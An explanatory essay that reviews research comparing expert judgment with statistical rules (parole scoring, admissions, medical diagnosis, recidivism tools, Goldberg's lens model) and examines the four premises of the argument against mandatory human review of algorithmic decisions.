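# Clinical versus Actuarial Prediction and the Case Against Mandatory Human Review

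## Two ways of making a prediction, and the argument over human review

Psychologists and decision researchers have long asked whether an expert who thinks a case over (clinical prediction) can predict a person's behavior or the course of an illness better than a fixed formula that uses the same facts (actuarial prediction). The psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous with a 1954 book, although the sociologist Ernest Burgess had already tried out a points table on Illinois parolees in 1928. Researchers have since compared experts and formulas on medical diagnosis, university admissions, bankruptcy, parole violation and much else, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. Some people conclude from this record that the law should not require a person to approve a decision that an algorithm makes more accurately than people do.

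### One file, two procedures

Parole authorities have used both methods, so an invented parole case can show the difference. A prisoner robbed a shop when he was 24. He had two earlier convictions, one of which had sent him to prison for a year. At the time of the robbery, he had been free for eighteen months and was not on parole or probation. His file contains this history, reports from prison staff, and a record of his conduct in prison.

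*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the four stages a file like his went through in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. The prison staff wrote a summary recommendation, a case analyst looked at it, an interviewer talked to the prisoner, and the parole board decided. The interviewer rated the prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of future dangerous crime and potential for assault, each on a scale of four or five points, and then recommended release or refusal. In 743 cases that reached a final decision, the board departed from the interviewer's recommendation once, so in practice the outcome depended on the interviewer's judgment of the file and the conversation.

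A clinical judgment is a prediction that a person reaches by weighing the facts in their head. It is called "clinical" because the dispute began over psychologists and psychiatrists, but a dean who reads applications and a loan officer make clinical judgments too.

The federal system handles the same file differently. Under the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013), an examiner works out a "salient factor score" between 0 and 10, where a higher score means a better prognosis. The invented prisoner's score comes out like this:

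| Item in the scoring manual | His file | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | Two | 1 |
| Prior commitments of more than thirty days | One | 1 |
| Age at the offense, read together with prior commitments | 24, one commitment | 2 |
| At least three years in the community since the last commitment | No | 0 |
| Free of probation, parole, confinement and escape status at the offense | Yes | 1 |
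| Aged 41 or more at the offense | No | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

A score of 5 counts as a "fair" prognosis. If he had been 26 at the time of the robbery, he would have scored 6, which counts as "good". Two examiners who follow the manual correctly will get the same number, whether or not they like him.

The table is a mechanical rule, a fixed procedure that always turns the same facts into the same prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, also count regression equations, simple sums of points, actuarial tables and computer programs as mechanical rules, so long as anyone can reproduce the output exactly. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, treats "mechanical rule" and "algorithm" as synonyms.

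An actuarial rule (or statistical rule) is a mechanical rule based on recorded frequencies of past outcomes. One example is the salient factor score, which the U.S. Parole Commission calls an "actuarial table" in *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (1995). Its frequencies came from a study that Hoffman and Beck, two researchers at the federal parole board, reported in *Parole Decision-Making* (1974). Clerks coded more than sixty facts about each of 902 people who had left federal prisons in the first half of 1970. The researchers then checked what happened to each person within two years of release. They counted an outcome as favorable if the person had no new conviction with a sentence of sixty days or more, no return to prison for a technical violation (a breach of release conditions without a new conviction), and no outstanding warrant for absconding.

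They tested 66 variables against that outcome and kept nine, which gave a score from 0 to 11. They dropped some predictive variables for being rare, overlapping with another item, or seeming unethical to use, as with arrests that had not led to a conviction. On a fresh set of 1,581 released prisoners, 55.4% of those in the "poor" band had a favorable outcome, against 68.4% in the "fair" band, 79.1% in the "good" band and 91.2% in the "very good" band. More than half of the people in the "poor" band therefore did well by this measure, so a label of this kind does not settle a case on its own. The 2013 table has fewer items and different cut-offs, so these percentages do not apply to the invented prisoner. A copy of the federal rules that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 still lists the score as the first category of a points table for parole.

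Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. Recht gives the example of eligibility for a tax credit, which depends on fixed thresholds of income and expenses rather than on outcomes for earlier claimants. He describes actuarial rules as what people called machine learning a decade ago and now call AI.

### Collecting facts and combining them

Both procedures needed people to produce the file. Somebody recorded the convictions, somebody wrote up the man's behavior in prison, and a clerk or examiner decided whether a particular sentence counted as a "commitment". This work is data collection. The next step, data combination, turns the collected facts into one prediction. The interviewer combined them mentally, while with the table, they were added up.

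Meehl's question is whether clinical judgment or an actuarial rule predicts more accurately when each uses a fixed body of facts to choose among a small set of possible outcomes. It concerns only how the facts are combined, whatever kind of facts they are. Grove and Meehl point out that a psychologist can interpret test scores informally, and that a formula can use material that wasn't originally numerical, such as a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" or a skilled clinician's rating on a scale. The Pennsylvania interviewer's rating of assaultive potential could likewise be an item in a points table. So a result in favor of rules would be a reason to stop relying on clinical judgment to combine the facts, but not a reason to stop using interviewers to collect them.

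Dawes and colleagues concede that it is not always clear where coding ends and integration begins. They ask whether a "gestalt characteristic", an overall impression of a case, is a fact to feed into a formula or already a combination of facts. The boundary also changes with technology. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, which widens the range of facts a rule can use without a person translating them first.

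### Predictions and decisions

A score of 5 helps predict what the prisoner is likely to do, but it doesn't determine how long he should stay in prison. For that, the U.S. Parole Commission uses a second table, which combines the prognosis with the severity of the offense. Robbery is normally in category five of eight, where a "fair" prognosis gives a customary range of 48 to 60 months. A man with the same score who had forged checks for a few hundred dollars would be in category two, where the range is 12 to 16 months.

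A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and a decision is a choice about what to do. Hoffman and Beck compare their score to a weather report that gives a 60% chance of rain. The report helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, but the decision also depends on how much they mind getting wet.

Decisions still depend on predictions. Grove and Meehl address the complaint that clinicians want to change behavior, not merely forecast it. They reply that anyone who picks an intervention believes it will make a good outcome more likely or a bad one less likely, and that doing nothing is also an option with consequences. I think that is right, but a decision also depends on the value of the outcomes, which their reply doesn't address.

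The distinction matters for human review because a person can disagree with an algorithm on either ground. The federal guidelines treat the two separately. An examiner may set aside the score when a clinical evaluation of risk warrants it, and the scoring manual suggests some reasons for doing so, such as serious or repeated military misconduct that the table does not count. An examiner may also accept the score and still go outside the range of months, for instance because the offender was extremely cruel to the victim. Follow-up data can test the examiner's judgment about risk, but not the judgment that cruelty deserves another year.

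### Three forms of human review

When an expert and a rule disagree about a case, the decision can follow only one of them. Grove and Meehl make this point against people who say they "use both" methods. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. Human review is one way to settle such disagreements. A reviewer sees the rule's output and may accept or change it. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the rule's recommendation.

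One form of review requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. In federal parole, for example, a recommendation from a panel of hearing examiners has no force until a Regional Commissioner approves it. The commissioner reviews the work of other people, but if an algorithm replaced the examiners, a person would still have to approve every case, including the ones nobody disputes.

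Under a looser arrangement, the reviewer can override the rule at will but need not approve each case. The rule's output stands unless the reviewer steps in. Institutions can put conditions on this power. When the salient factor score came into use, examiners who thought it substantially inaccurate could substitute their own judgment, but had to explain and justify the change in writing, according to Hoffman and Beck.

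With review on request, a person looks at a decision only after it takes effect, and only if someone affected by it asks. Suppose the prisoner complains that his score includes a conviction that a court later set aside because he was innocent. The manual excludes such convictions, so a reviewer could correct the score without making any prediction.

Mandatory human review is a legal or institutional requirement that a person examine a decision an algorithm has made or recommended, with the power to change it. The requirement can take several forms, alone or in combination, which differ widely in how many cases a person reviews and who picks those cases.

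Reviewers can reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment, a tendency called algorithm aversion. They can also make the opposite mistake and accept an algorithm's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias.

### The argument against mandatory review

The case against requiring a person's approval rests on four premises:

1. The rule is at least as accurate as the expert.
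2. Reviewers who can override the rule lower its accuracy on average.
3. Average accuracy on the measured outcome is the right standard.
4. A legal requirement of review causes this loss of accuracy and brings nothing that outweighs it.

If all four hold for a type of decision, the law should not require human review of it. Each can fail even when the other three hold.

The research that began with Burgess and Meehl supports premise 1. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. But this average doesn't show that any particular rule is more accurate than an expert. Hoffman and Beck warned that a table like theirs may become less useful as the population changes, and that someone must keep retesting it. If a rule is out of date and the expert now does better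 alone, the obvious remedy is to drop or repair the rule, which is a different reform from removing the reviewer.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. An interviewer who predicts less accurately than the table over a thousand cases might still improve on it by changing only ten of its predictions, if the table was wrong about those ten. The interviewer may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the rule lacks. In the extreme version, called a broken-leg case, the missing fact is rare and decisive. The name comes from Meehl's example of a man who goes to the movies almost every Friday but has just broken his leg. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence about what reviewers do when they can see a rule's output. Dawes and colleagues cite experiments in which experts saw a rule's output, tried to improve on it and did worse than the rule alone, though they say that only a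 small number of contexts had been studied.

Premise 3 makes the dispute partly moral. Hoffman and Beck defend the standard as fair. They argue that a parole board that makes thousands of decisions will inevitably make some errors, and that the fairest policy is the one that makes the fewest. Recht answers that judging by averages is a choice, and that once everyone accepts it the statistical rule wins almost by definition, because fitting a rule to past rates is the natural way to do well on future rates. He adds that the people a decision affects care more about its impact on the individual than on the average. The choice of measured outcome deserves as much suspicion as the choice to judge by averages. In Hoffman and Beck's data, a new murder conviction and a return to prison for a technical violation each count as one unfavorable outcome. Someone could accept that the table predicts that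 outcome better than every examiner and still deny that it is what a parole system should minimize.

Premise 4 is the only one about law, and it contains two claims. The first is that the legal requirement causes the loss of accuracy. If an agency would keep its reviewers anyway, repealing the requirement would not improve accuracy. Nor would it if reviewers approve everything unread, though repeal could then save their salaries. The second claim is that review has no benefit large enough to make up for the errors. Possible benefits include catching a wrongly entered conviction, giving the prisoner reasons he can contest, and having a person who answers for the result.

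How much the argument relies on this last claim depends on how strictly one reads premise 3. If average accuracy is all that counts, reasons and accountability matter only if they improve the predictions. If accuracy is only the main thing that counts, a defender of the argument has to show that the errors review causes outweigh its benefits, and a comparison of experts with formulas is not enough to show that.

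## What studies comparing experts with statistical rules found

Evidence for premise 1, that the rule is at least as accurate as the expert, starts with Burgess's 1928 parole study. Grove and Meehl know of no earlier comparison between expert and statistical predictions of behavior. Later reviews mostly combine results from similar comparisons.

### Parolees, freshmen and psychiatric patients

Burgess had records on 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. (Meehl's 1954 book gives the total as 1,000, a slip that Grove and Meehl corrected.) He took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime, the sentence, age and the number of earlier offenses. Experts had already sorted these facts into favorable and unfavorable signs, and Burgess counted the signs, giving each the same weight.

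Three prison psychiatrists also gave their impressions of who would succeed on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They made no prediction for a sizable fraction of the parolees, while the count produced one for everyone. They had access to all 21 facts, although nobody knows how many they used. Grove and Meehl conclude that even this crude method beat clinical judgment. That conclusion is a little generous to the count, since the psychiatrists did better at predicting success, though only among the parolees for whom they made a prediction.

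A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less well for the next group, because part of the original fit was luck. Statisticians call this loss shrinkage, and it is a common worry about formulas. It hardly applies to Burgess's formula, because he chose his list of facts in advance and fitted no weights.

Sarbin's 1943 study gave the experts a much larger advantage in information. It compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshmen's grades from two numbers, a college aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors had both numbers, as well as a preliminary interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, further aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form in which the student described things such as hobbies, siblings and whether there was a quiet place to study at home. They then interviewed the student themselves.

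The counselors and the equation did about equally well for women, but the equation did better for men. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, list the correlations between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means the predictions carry no information and 1 means a perfect fit. In one group of 89 students, the correlation was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counselors. In the other group, of 73 students, it was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counselors. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for, which is about 20% and 12% in the second group. This matches the eight-point gap that Grove and Meehl report for the men. Unlike Grove and Meehl, Kuncel and colleagues also list interviews and personality scores among the equation's inputs.

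The widest gap came from Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. She built a scale of 30 items, which raters scored from a patient's social history and psychiatric examination, and she set the weights by judgment from what earlier studies had emphasized. The psychiatric staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment. Afterwards, a staff meeting decided which of five outcomes each patient had reached. The hit rates, which Grove and Meehl read off a graph in Wittman's paper, were as follows:

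| Outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Weighted by group size, that is about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced their later judgments of the outcome, so the true gap may have been wider.

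Some of the scale's items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, but one was whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The scale therefore relied on the kind of impressions that psychiatrists form anyway, so better information is unlikely to explain why it outperformed them.

### From Meehl's tally to the meta-analysis of 136 studies

By 1954, Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical methods, depending on how one classifies borderline cases. He scored only one, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, in the clinicians' favor. But the test statistics in that study were inflated, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie. With that correction, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every comparison.

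The book alarmed clinicians and prompted a series of new comparisons. Over the following decades, the rule did significantly better in about three fifths of the studies, and the rest were ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit the ties to the rule because a rule usually costs less. This mixes a judgment about cost into a count of accuracy, though a hospital choosing between two methods might well reason the same way.

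Grove and colleagues then replaced the tally with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of the results of separate studies. They included studies of predictions about human behavior or health that were published in English since the 1920s and reported results for at least one human judgment and one mechanical rule. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. The human judges ranged from people with no experience to medical subspecialists, and the rules from a single cut-off score to early artificial intelligence.

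They excluded studies in which the two methods predicted for different people, since one method might have had easier cases. They also excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment and the rule could not, a problem in Burgess's study, where clinicians were undecided about some parolees. Finally, they excluded studies that reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly", without figures, which probably removed some ties.

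The remaining condition was that the clinician and the rule had to use the same facts, or one had to use a subset of the other's. In practice, no study gave the rule more information than the clinician, and most gave the clinician more. Grove and Meehl point out that this bias can only help the clinician, so it cannot explain a result in the rule's favor.

Some studies contributed many comparisons. One by Goldberg in 1965 tested two groups of judges against a very large number of formulas for reading a personality test. To stop such studies from dominating the count, Grove and colleagues represented each study by the median difference between its rules and its clinicians. They converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale, on which zero means equal accuracy. A difference of at least 0.1 counted as a win for one side, and anything smaller counted as a tie.

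On that scale, 0.1 is the gap between a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a rule that is right 60% of the time, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. The same gap is fewer percentage points when accuracy is higher. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, a rule needs only a little over 95% to be counted as better. The authors call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and say they wanted to count only differences that might have practical importance. An agency that decides thousands of cases a year might think smaller differences matter too. If its examiners are right half the time, a rule that is right 58% of the time would avoid 80 errors per thousand cases, but the study would still be counted as a tie.

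By this measure, Grove and Meehl counted 64 wins for the rule, 64 ties and 8 wins for the clinician. The clinicians' eight wins had no obvious feature in common, such as a subject area or type of clinician. This disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better. They attributed these wins to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information. Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, as quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives the clinicians' share as "not more than 5 percent", slightly below the actual 5.9% (8 of 136).

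These counts appeared in 1996, ahead of the full paper, which was published in 2000 and gives more cautious ranges. Depending on the analysis, the rule did substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies, and the clinician in 6 to 16%. The figures vary because a study with dozens of comparisons has no single result, so the count depends on how those comparisons are combined. The earlier count of 64 to 8, out of 136 studies, corresponds to 47% and 6%, the end of each range most favorable to the rules. If the opposite ends, 33% and 16%, come from the same analysis, the rules won about twice as often as the clinicians rather than eight times as often. That would still be a clear lead, but chance and extra information would seem less adequate as an explanation for the clinicians' wins.

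### Mental health, hiring and admissions

Two later meta-analyses looked at narrower fields. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) collected 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. Across 92 effect sizes, the statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. In the most stringent sample, with 48 effect sizes, they were 13% more accurate. The size of the advantage depended on the type of prediction, the setting the data came from, the kind of formula, and how much information was available to each method. The result agrees with Grove and colleagues' earlier finding but isn't fully independent of it, because they had searched the same decades of mental health research.

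Kuncel and colleagues turned to employers and universities, with 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study had to compare a formula with expert judgment in predicting the same outcome, and the formula could never use information that the expert lacked. They also refused to credit a formula whose author had first looked at which facts predicted the outcome and then kept the best ones. The average correlations between prediction and outcome were:

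| Outcome predicted | Rule | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule's predictions have a correlation with job performance more than 50% higher than the expert's. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that if an employer hires three applicants in ten, having experts rather than a rule combine the information loses about a quarter of the additional acceptable hires that the selection system would produce. Neither method predicts job performance well. Even the rule accounts for only about a fifth of the measured variation, although errors in measuring performance probably make both methods look less accurate than they are.

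Shrinkage is a more serious concern here than it was for Burgess, because many of these formulas had fitted weights. In one sample of 35 employees, a formula reached a correlation of 0.82 with advancement, but it should not be expected to do as well with another 35. Kuncel and colleagues therefore adjusted the fitted formulas downward in two ways. The stricter adjustment estimates how well a formula would do if an employer took its weights from one sample and applied them unchanged to new people. Under that adjustment, the rule's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not overtake it.

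Before any such adjustment, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. This study largely explains the near-tie in the last row of the table. The experts' average of 0.46 in that row is based on only 161 students, and without those 38 it would fall to about 0.38. It would be unfair to exclude the only result in which the experts did better, but an average that depends so heavily on one small study can't show that faculty predict success outside of grades as well as formulas do.

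### Objections to the record

About half of the studies in the 1996 count were ties, and critics can fairly ask why that counts as a victory for rules. The usual reply is that clinicians needed extra information to reach a tie. This reply works as an answer to Meehl's question about combining facts. If a counselor with an interview and eight pages of background only matches an equation with two inputs, something has gone wrong in how the counselor combined the information.

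It works less well as an argument about human review. A real reviewer will often have the extra information too, so what matters is their accuracy when they use it. If they are then about as accurate as the rule, replacing them may save money but won't noticeably reduce the number of errors. A tie also leaves open which side was slightly ahead. A study in which the clinician was right 58% of the time and the rule 50% would count as a tie, even though premise 1 would be false in that case.

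Grove and Meehl found that experience made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against rules, and that years of professional training made no real difference either. The inclusion of novices in some studies therefore seems unlikely to explain the clinicians' poor results. The experts in the hiring studies also knew the jobs and organizations in question. A particular clinician could still beat the rule, since these results are averages over many clinicians. An institution that suspects it employs such a person would have to record that person's forecasts and compare their accuracy with the rule's.

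The objection that the data are old is harder to answer. Grove and colleagues covered fields well beyond mental health, including medical diagnosis and the bankruptcy of firms, so the result doesn't depend on studies from when psychiatry was weaker. But 19 of the 25 samples in the hiring and admissions review date from before 1990. Experts now have better tests and records than Wittman's psychiatrists did, while rules have better data and more computing power. We can't determine from the old studies whether experts or rules have improved more.

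### Diagnostic rules in medicine

A review of more recent medical studies was less favorable to rules. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles, appendicitis and malaria. They included a rule only if it had been tested on patients other than those used to build it. Grove and Meehl list no such requirement among their inclusion criteria, so the medical rules had to meet a stricter standard.

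Sanders and colleagues also used two measures of accuracy. They counted how many patients each method cleared, since these people might avoid further tests or treatment, and how many of the cleared patients had the disease. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, and in nine of those the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons. In the remaining two it missed fewer but gave more false alarms. They conclude that such rules "are rarely superior to clinical judgment".

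Much of this pattern comes down to where each side drew the line between "probably ill" and "probably healthy". A 2006 study of 413 patients with a suspected clot in the lungs, whose figures appear in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, shows how this works. About 18% of the patients had a clot. Researchers applied the Wells score, a points table for this diagnosis, with two different cut-offs, and compared it with the doctors' own estimates:

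| Method | Clots detected | Patients without a clot whom it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Wells score, cut-off 2 | 95% | 19% |
| Doctors | 86% | 38% |
| Wells score, cut-off 4 | 83% | 41% |

The same score looks safer than the doctors with the lower cut-off and better at sparing people unnecessary scans with the higher one. The doctors' results fall between the two, very close to where an intermediate cut-off would probably land. In this study, the score and the doctors were about equally good at distinguishing patients with clots from those without, but they differed in how likely a clot had to seem before a patient was sent for a scan. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

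This helps to explain the contrast with the older reviews, where a hit rate often combined both kinds of error, but it doesn't explain all of the doctors' successes. Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so it can't account for cases where doctors did better on both. In a 2013 study of 1,038 patients with suspected lung clots, doctors detected 90% of the clots and the revised Geneva score, another points table, detected 89%, but doctors correctly cleared 58% of the patients without a clot and the score cleared 33%. In another 2013 study, doctors detected 76% of leg clots and the Wells score detected 62%, while doctors cleared 89% of the patients without a clot and the score cleared 72%. In a malaria study of 382 patients, by contrast, a scoring algorithm did better on both, detecting 90% of cases against the doctors' 82% and clearing slightly more of the patients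 without malaria.

Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts, which limits what anyone should conclude from them. In many studies, researchers calculated the rule's result afterwards, possibly knowing the diagnosis, which would favor the rule. But in 33 of the 41 comparisons between a rule and doctors who had not seen its result, the doctors filled in a structured form about the patient before giving their view. Sanders and colleagues note that collecting facts systematically may make doctors more accurate, so the doctors in this review may have been better than doctors in ordinary practice.

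A hospital therefore can't infer from the 136 studies that its particular score for lung clots is as good as its emergency physicians.

### The dispute over predicting reoffending

The best-known recent challenge to the claim that rules predict better than people involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something close to a weighted sum of facts, much like the older actuarial rules, although people often discuss it as artificial intelligence.

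Tools of this kind are only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure them by the AUC, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The AUC covers every possible cut-off, so it avoids the difficulty that arose with the Wells score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions, including COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which an expert could match without being an exceptional forecaster.

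Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether predicting recidivism requires expertise. They recruited people online, most of whom had no knowledge of criminal justice, and showed them short descriptions of real defendants from Florida. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and were told after each answer whether they were right. They were about as accurate as the risk-assessment software COMPAS.

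In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and then changed its conditions. They got nearly the same result with a setup like the original, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants no longer learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions included more risk factors. The extra facts helped the algorithms more than the people, much as Sarbin's counselors had gained little from their interviews and eight-page forms.

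The feedback matters because it can teach people things the description doesn't contain, such as how common reoffending is in the group. Someone who repeatedly predicts new crimes and learns they were wrong will soon predict fewer. Judges get no such training, because the outcome of a release may take years to emerge and the judge may never hear of it. When defendants stay in jail, judges can't learn what they would have done outside. On both points, the conditions in which the algorithm did better than people are closer to those of a courtroom than the original experiment's were. The 2018 finding that people and the algorithm did equally well is therefore weak evidence that judges predict as well as risk tools do.

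It doesn't follow that the tools beat judges, because the participants were lay people reading a summary, and a judge also sees the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may pick up relevant facts that the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, but that fatigue or a defendant's manner may also mislead them. An experiment with written descriptions leaves out most of these influences. Studies of real judges include them, but researchers then have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results across both kinds of study as mixed.

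## Why simple rules match or beat experts

In most of the older comparisons, rules did at least as well as experts who had the same information or more. Researchers have offered several explanations, which account for different amounts of the gap. One of them follows from arithmetic about averages and requires no data about experts.

### People with identical files

Recht imagines a forecaster who predicts an outcome for each of N people. The outcome y is 1 if, say, the person reoffends, and 0 otherwise. The forecaster sees a fixed set of recorded facts about each person and turns them into a prediction p. A scoring function S(p, y), agreed in advance, gives the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all N people, and lower is better.

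People with identical facts must get identical predictions, so we can sort everyone into groups whose members have the same file. Suppose a group has n members, and a share q of them have the outcome 1. The average score is then a sum over the groups:

average score = sum of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The forecaster can choose p separately for each group, and the choice affects only the part in square brackets. That part contains only p, q and the agreed scoring function, so the best prediction for a group depends only on q, its outcome rate.

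The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, (p − y)². For a group with outcome rate q, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's rate. If three of ten people with identical files reoffend, a forecast of 30% for each of them averages 0.21, a forecast of 50% averages 0.25, and a forecast of 0% averages 0.30. Another scoring function may favor a different prediction. If only right and wrong answers count, for example, the best prediction for this group is that nobody will reoffend, which still follows from the rate because it is below 50%.

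Now suppose an expert reads the ten identical files and forecasts 10% for five of the people and 50% for the other five. These forecasts average 30%, which is exactly right. But if the split is unrelated to who reoffends, the expected score is 0.25, as bad as forecasting 50% for everyone.

The derivation proves that the best possible rule for a given set of facts is a statistical one, if predictions are judged by their average score. An expert with the same facts can match that rule by giving every group its true rate, but can't beat it.

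The derivation doesn't prove that any rule in use is close to the best one. Nobody knows a group's outcome rate in advance, so a rule has to use the rates of earlier people, who may differ from the new ones. Many groups are also too small to have a meaningful rate. Burgess scored 21 facts as 0 or 1, which allows 2,097,152 different files, but he had only 3,000 parolees. A rule for so many possible files needs a shortcut, such as adding up points, and the shortcut may be a poor one. Recht adds that a rule can go wrong because it uses too few facts, too many, or uninformative ones, or because data are missing. So the derivation can't explain why a count as crude as Burgess's should compete with psychiatrists.

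### Inconsistent judges

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) points out that clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they may judge the same case differently on different days. This inconsistency, which decision researchers also call noise, can only make predictions less accurate. Even a crude formula avoids it, because a mechanical rule by definition gives the same prediction whenever the inputs are the same.

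To separate inconsistency from other faults, Goldberg used the lens model equation, which psychologists had developed a few years earlier. It applies when a judge makes predictions from several numerical facts about each case. A researcher fits two weighted sums to those facts. One predicts the outcomes. The other predicts what the judge will say, and serves as a model of the judge. The judge's accuracy is then:

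r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Every symbol in it is a correlation:

- r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It shows how predictable the outcomes are from a weighted sum of these facts.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the model of the judge. It shows how closely the judge sticks to a weighted sum.
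- G is the correlation between the outputs of the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the facts roughly the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, that is, between the errors of the outcome formula and the judge's departures from the model. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the model in the right direction, perhaps after noticing a telling combination of facts.

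The model of the judge never departs from itself, so its accuracy is simply G·Re.

Suppose a judge has Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and G = 0.9, and that C is at first 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. The model of the judge has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it predicts better than the judge, even though the researcher needed no outcomes to build it. The best weighted sum would reach 0.70, so imperfect weights lower the judge's accuracy by 0.07 and departures from the model lower it by another 0.126.

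The judge can recover the 0.126 only through C. The two square roots are about 0.714 and 0.6, so the equation multiplies C by about 0.43. The judge therefore matches the model when C is about 0.29 and beats it when C is higher.

Rs can fall below 1 because a judge is inconsistent or because the judge consistently follows a rule more complicated than a weighted sum. Goldberg thought inconsistency was the main cause, because earlier research had found that a weighted sum predicts a judge's answers about as well as the judge's reliability allows. Dawes and colleagues go further and say that only the part of a judgment that a weighted sum can reproduce is consistently related to outcomes, though Goldberg's data suggest that this is slightly too strong.

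### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Those data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, roughly half of them diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Each patient had completed the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every profile from least to most psychotic. The task seemed to suit experts because many psychologists believed that the two conditions differed in the pattern of scores, which a weighted sum would miss.

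Goldberg built a model of each psychologist from that psychologist's ratings. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 pairs, and no psychologist beat the model by much. The result largely held in a harder test, in which Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. The models were more accurate in 72% of those comparisons.

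On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. By the equation, the psychologists lost about 0.07 by departing from their own models and regained between 0.04 and 0.05 because some departures were well judged. They did see something in the patterns, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modeling individual psychologists. This fits the noise explanation, since random errors in different directions cancel out. But averaging also evens out personal quirks in how people weigh the scores, so less noise may not explain all of the improvement. Modeling the averaged ratings reduced the correlation slightly, to 0.33. To use averaging, an agency would have to pay many experts to read every file.

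All of these figures are well below 0.46, the accuracy of the weighted sum that best fitted the diagnoses. Replacing the typical psychologist with a model of that psychologist closed only 0.03 of the 0.18 gap. The psychologists' main problem in this study was weighting the scores wrongly, an error that a faithful model of their judgments reproduces.

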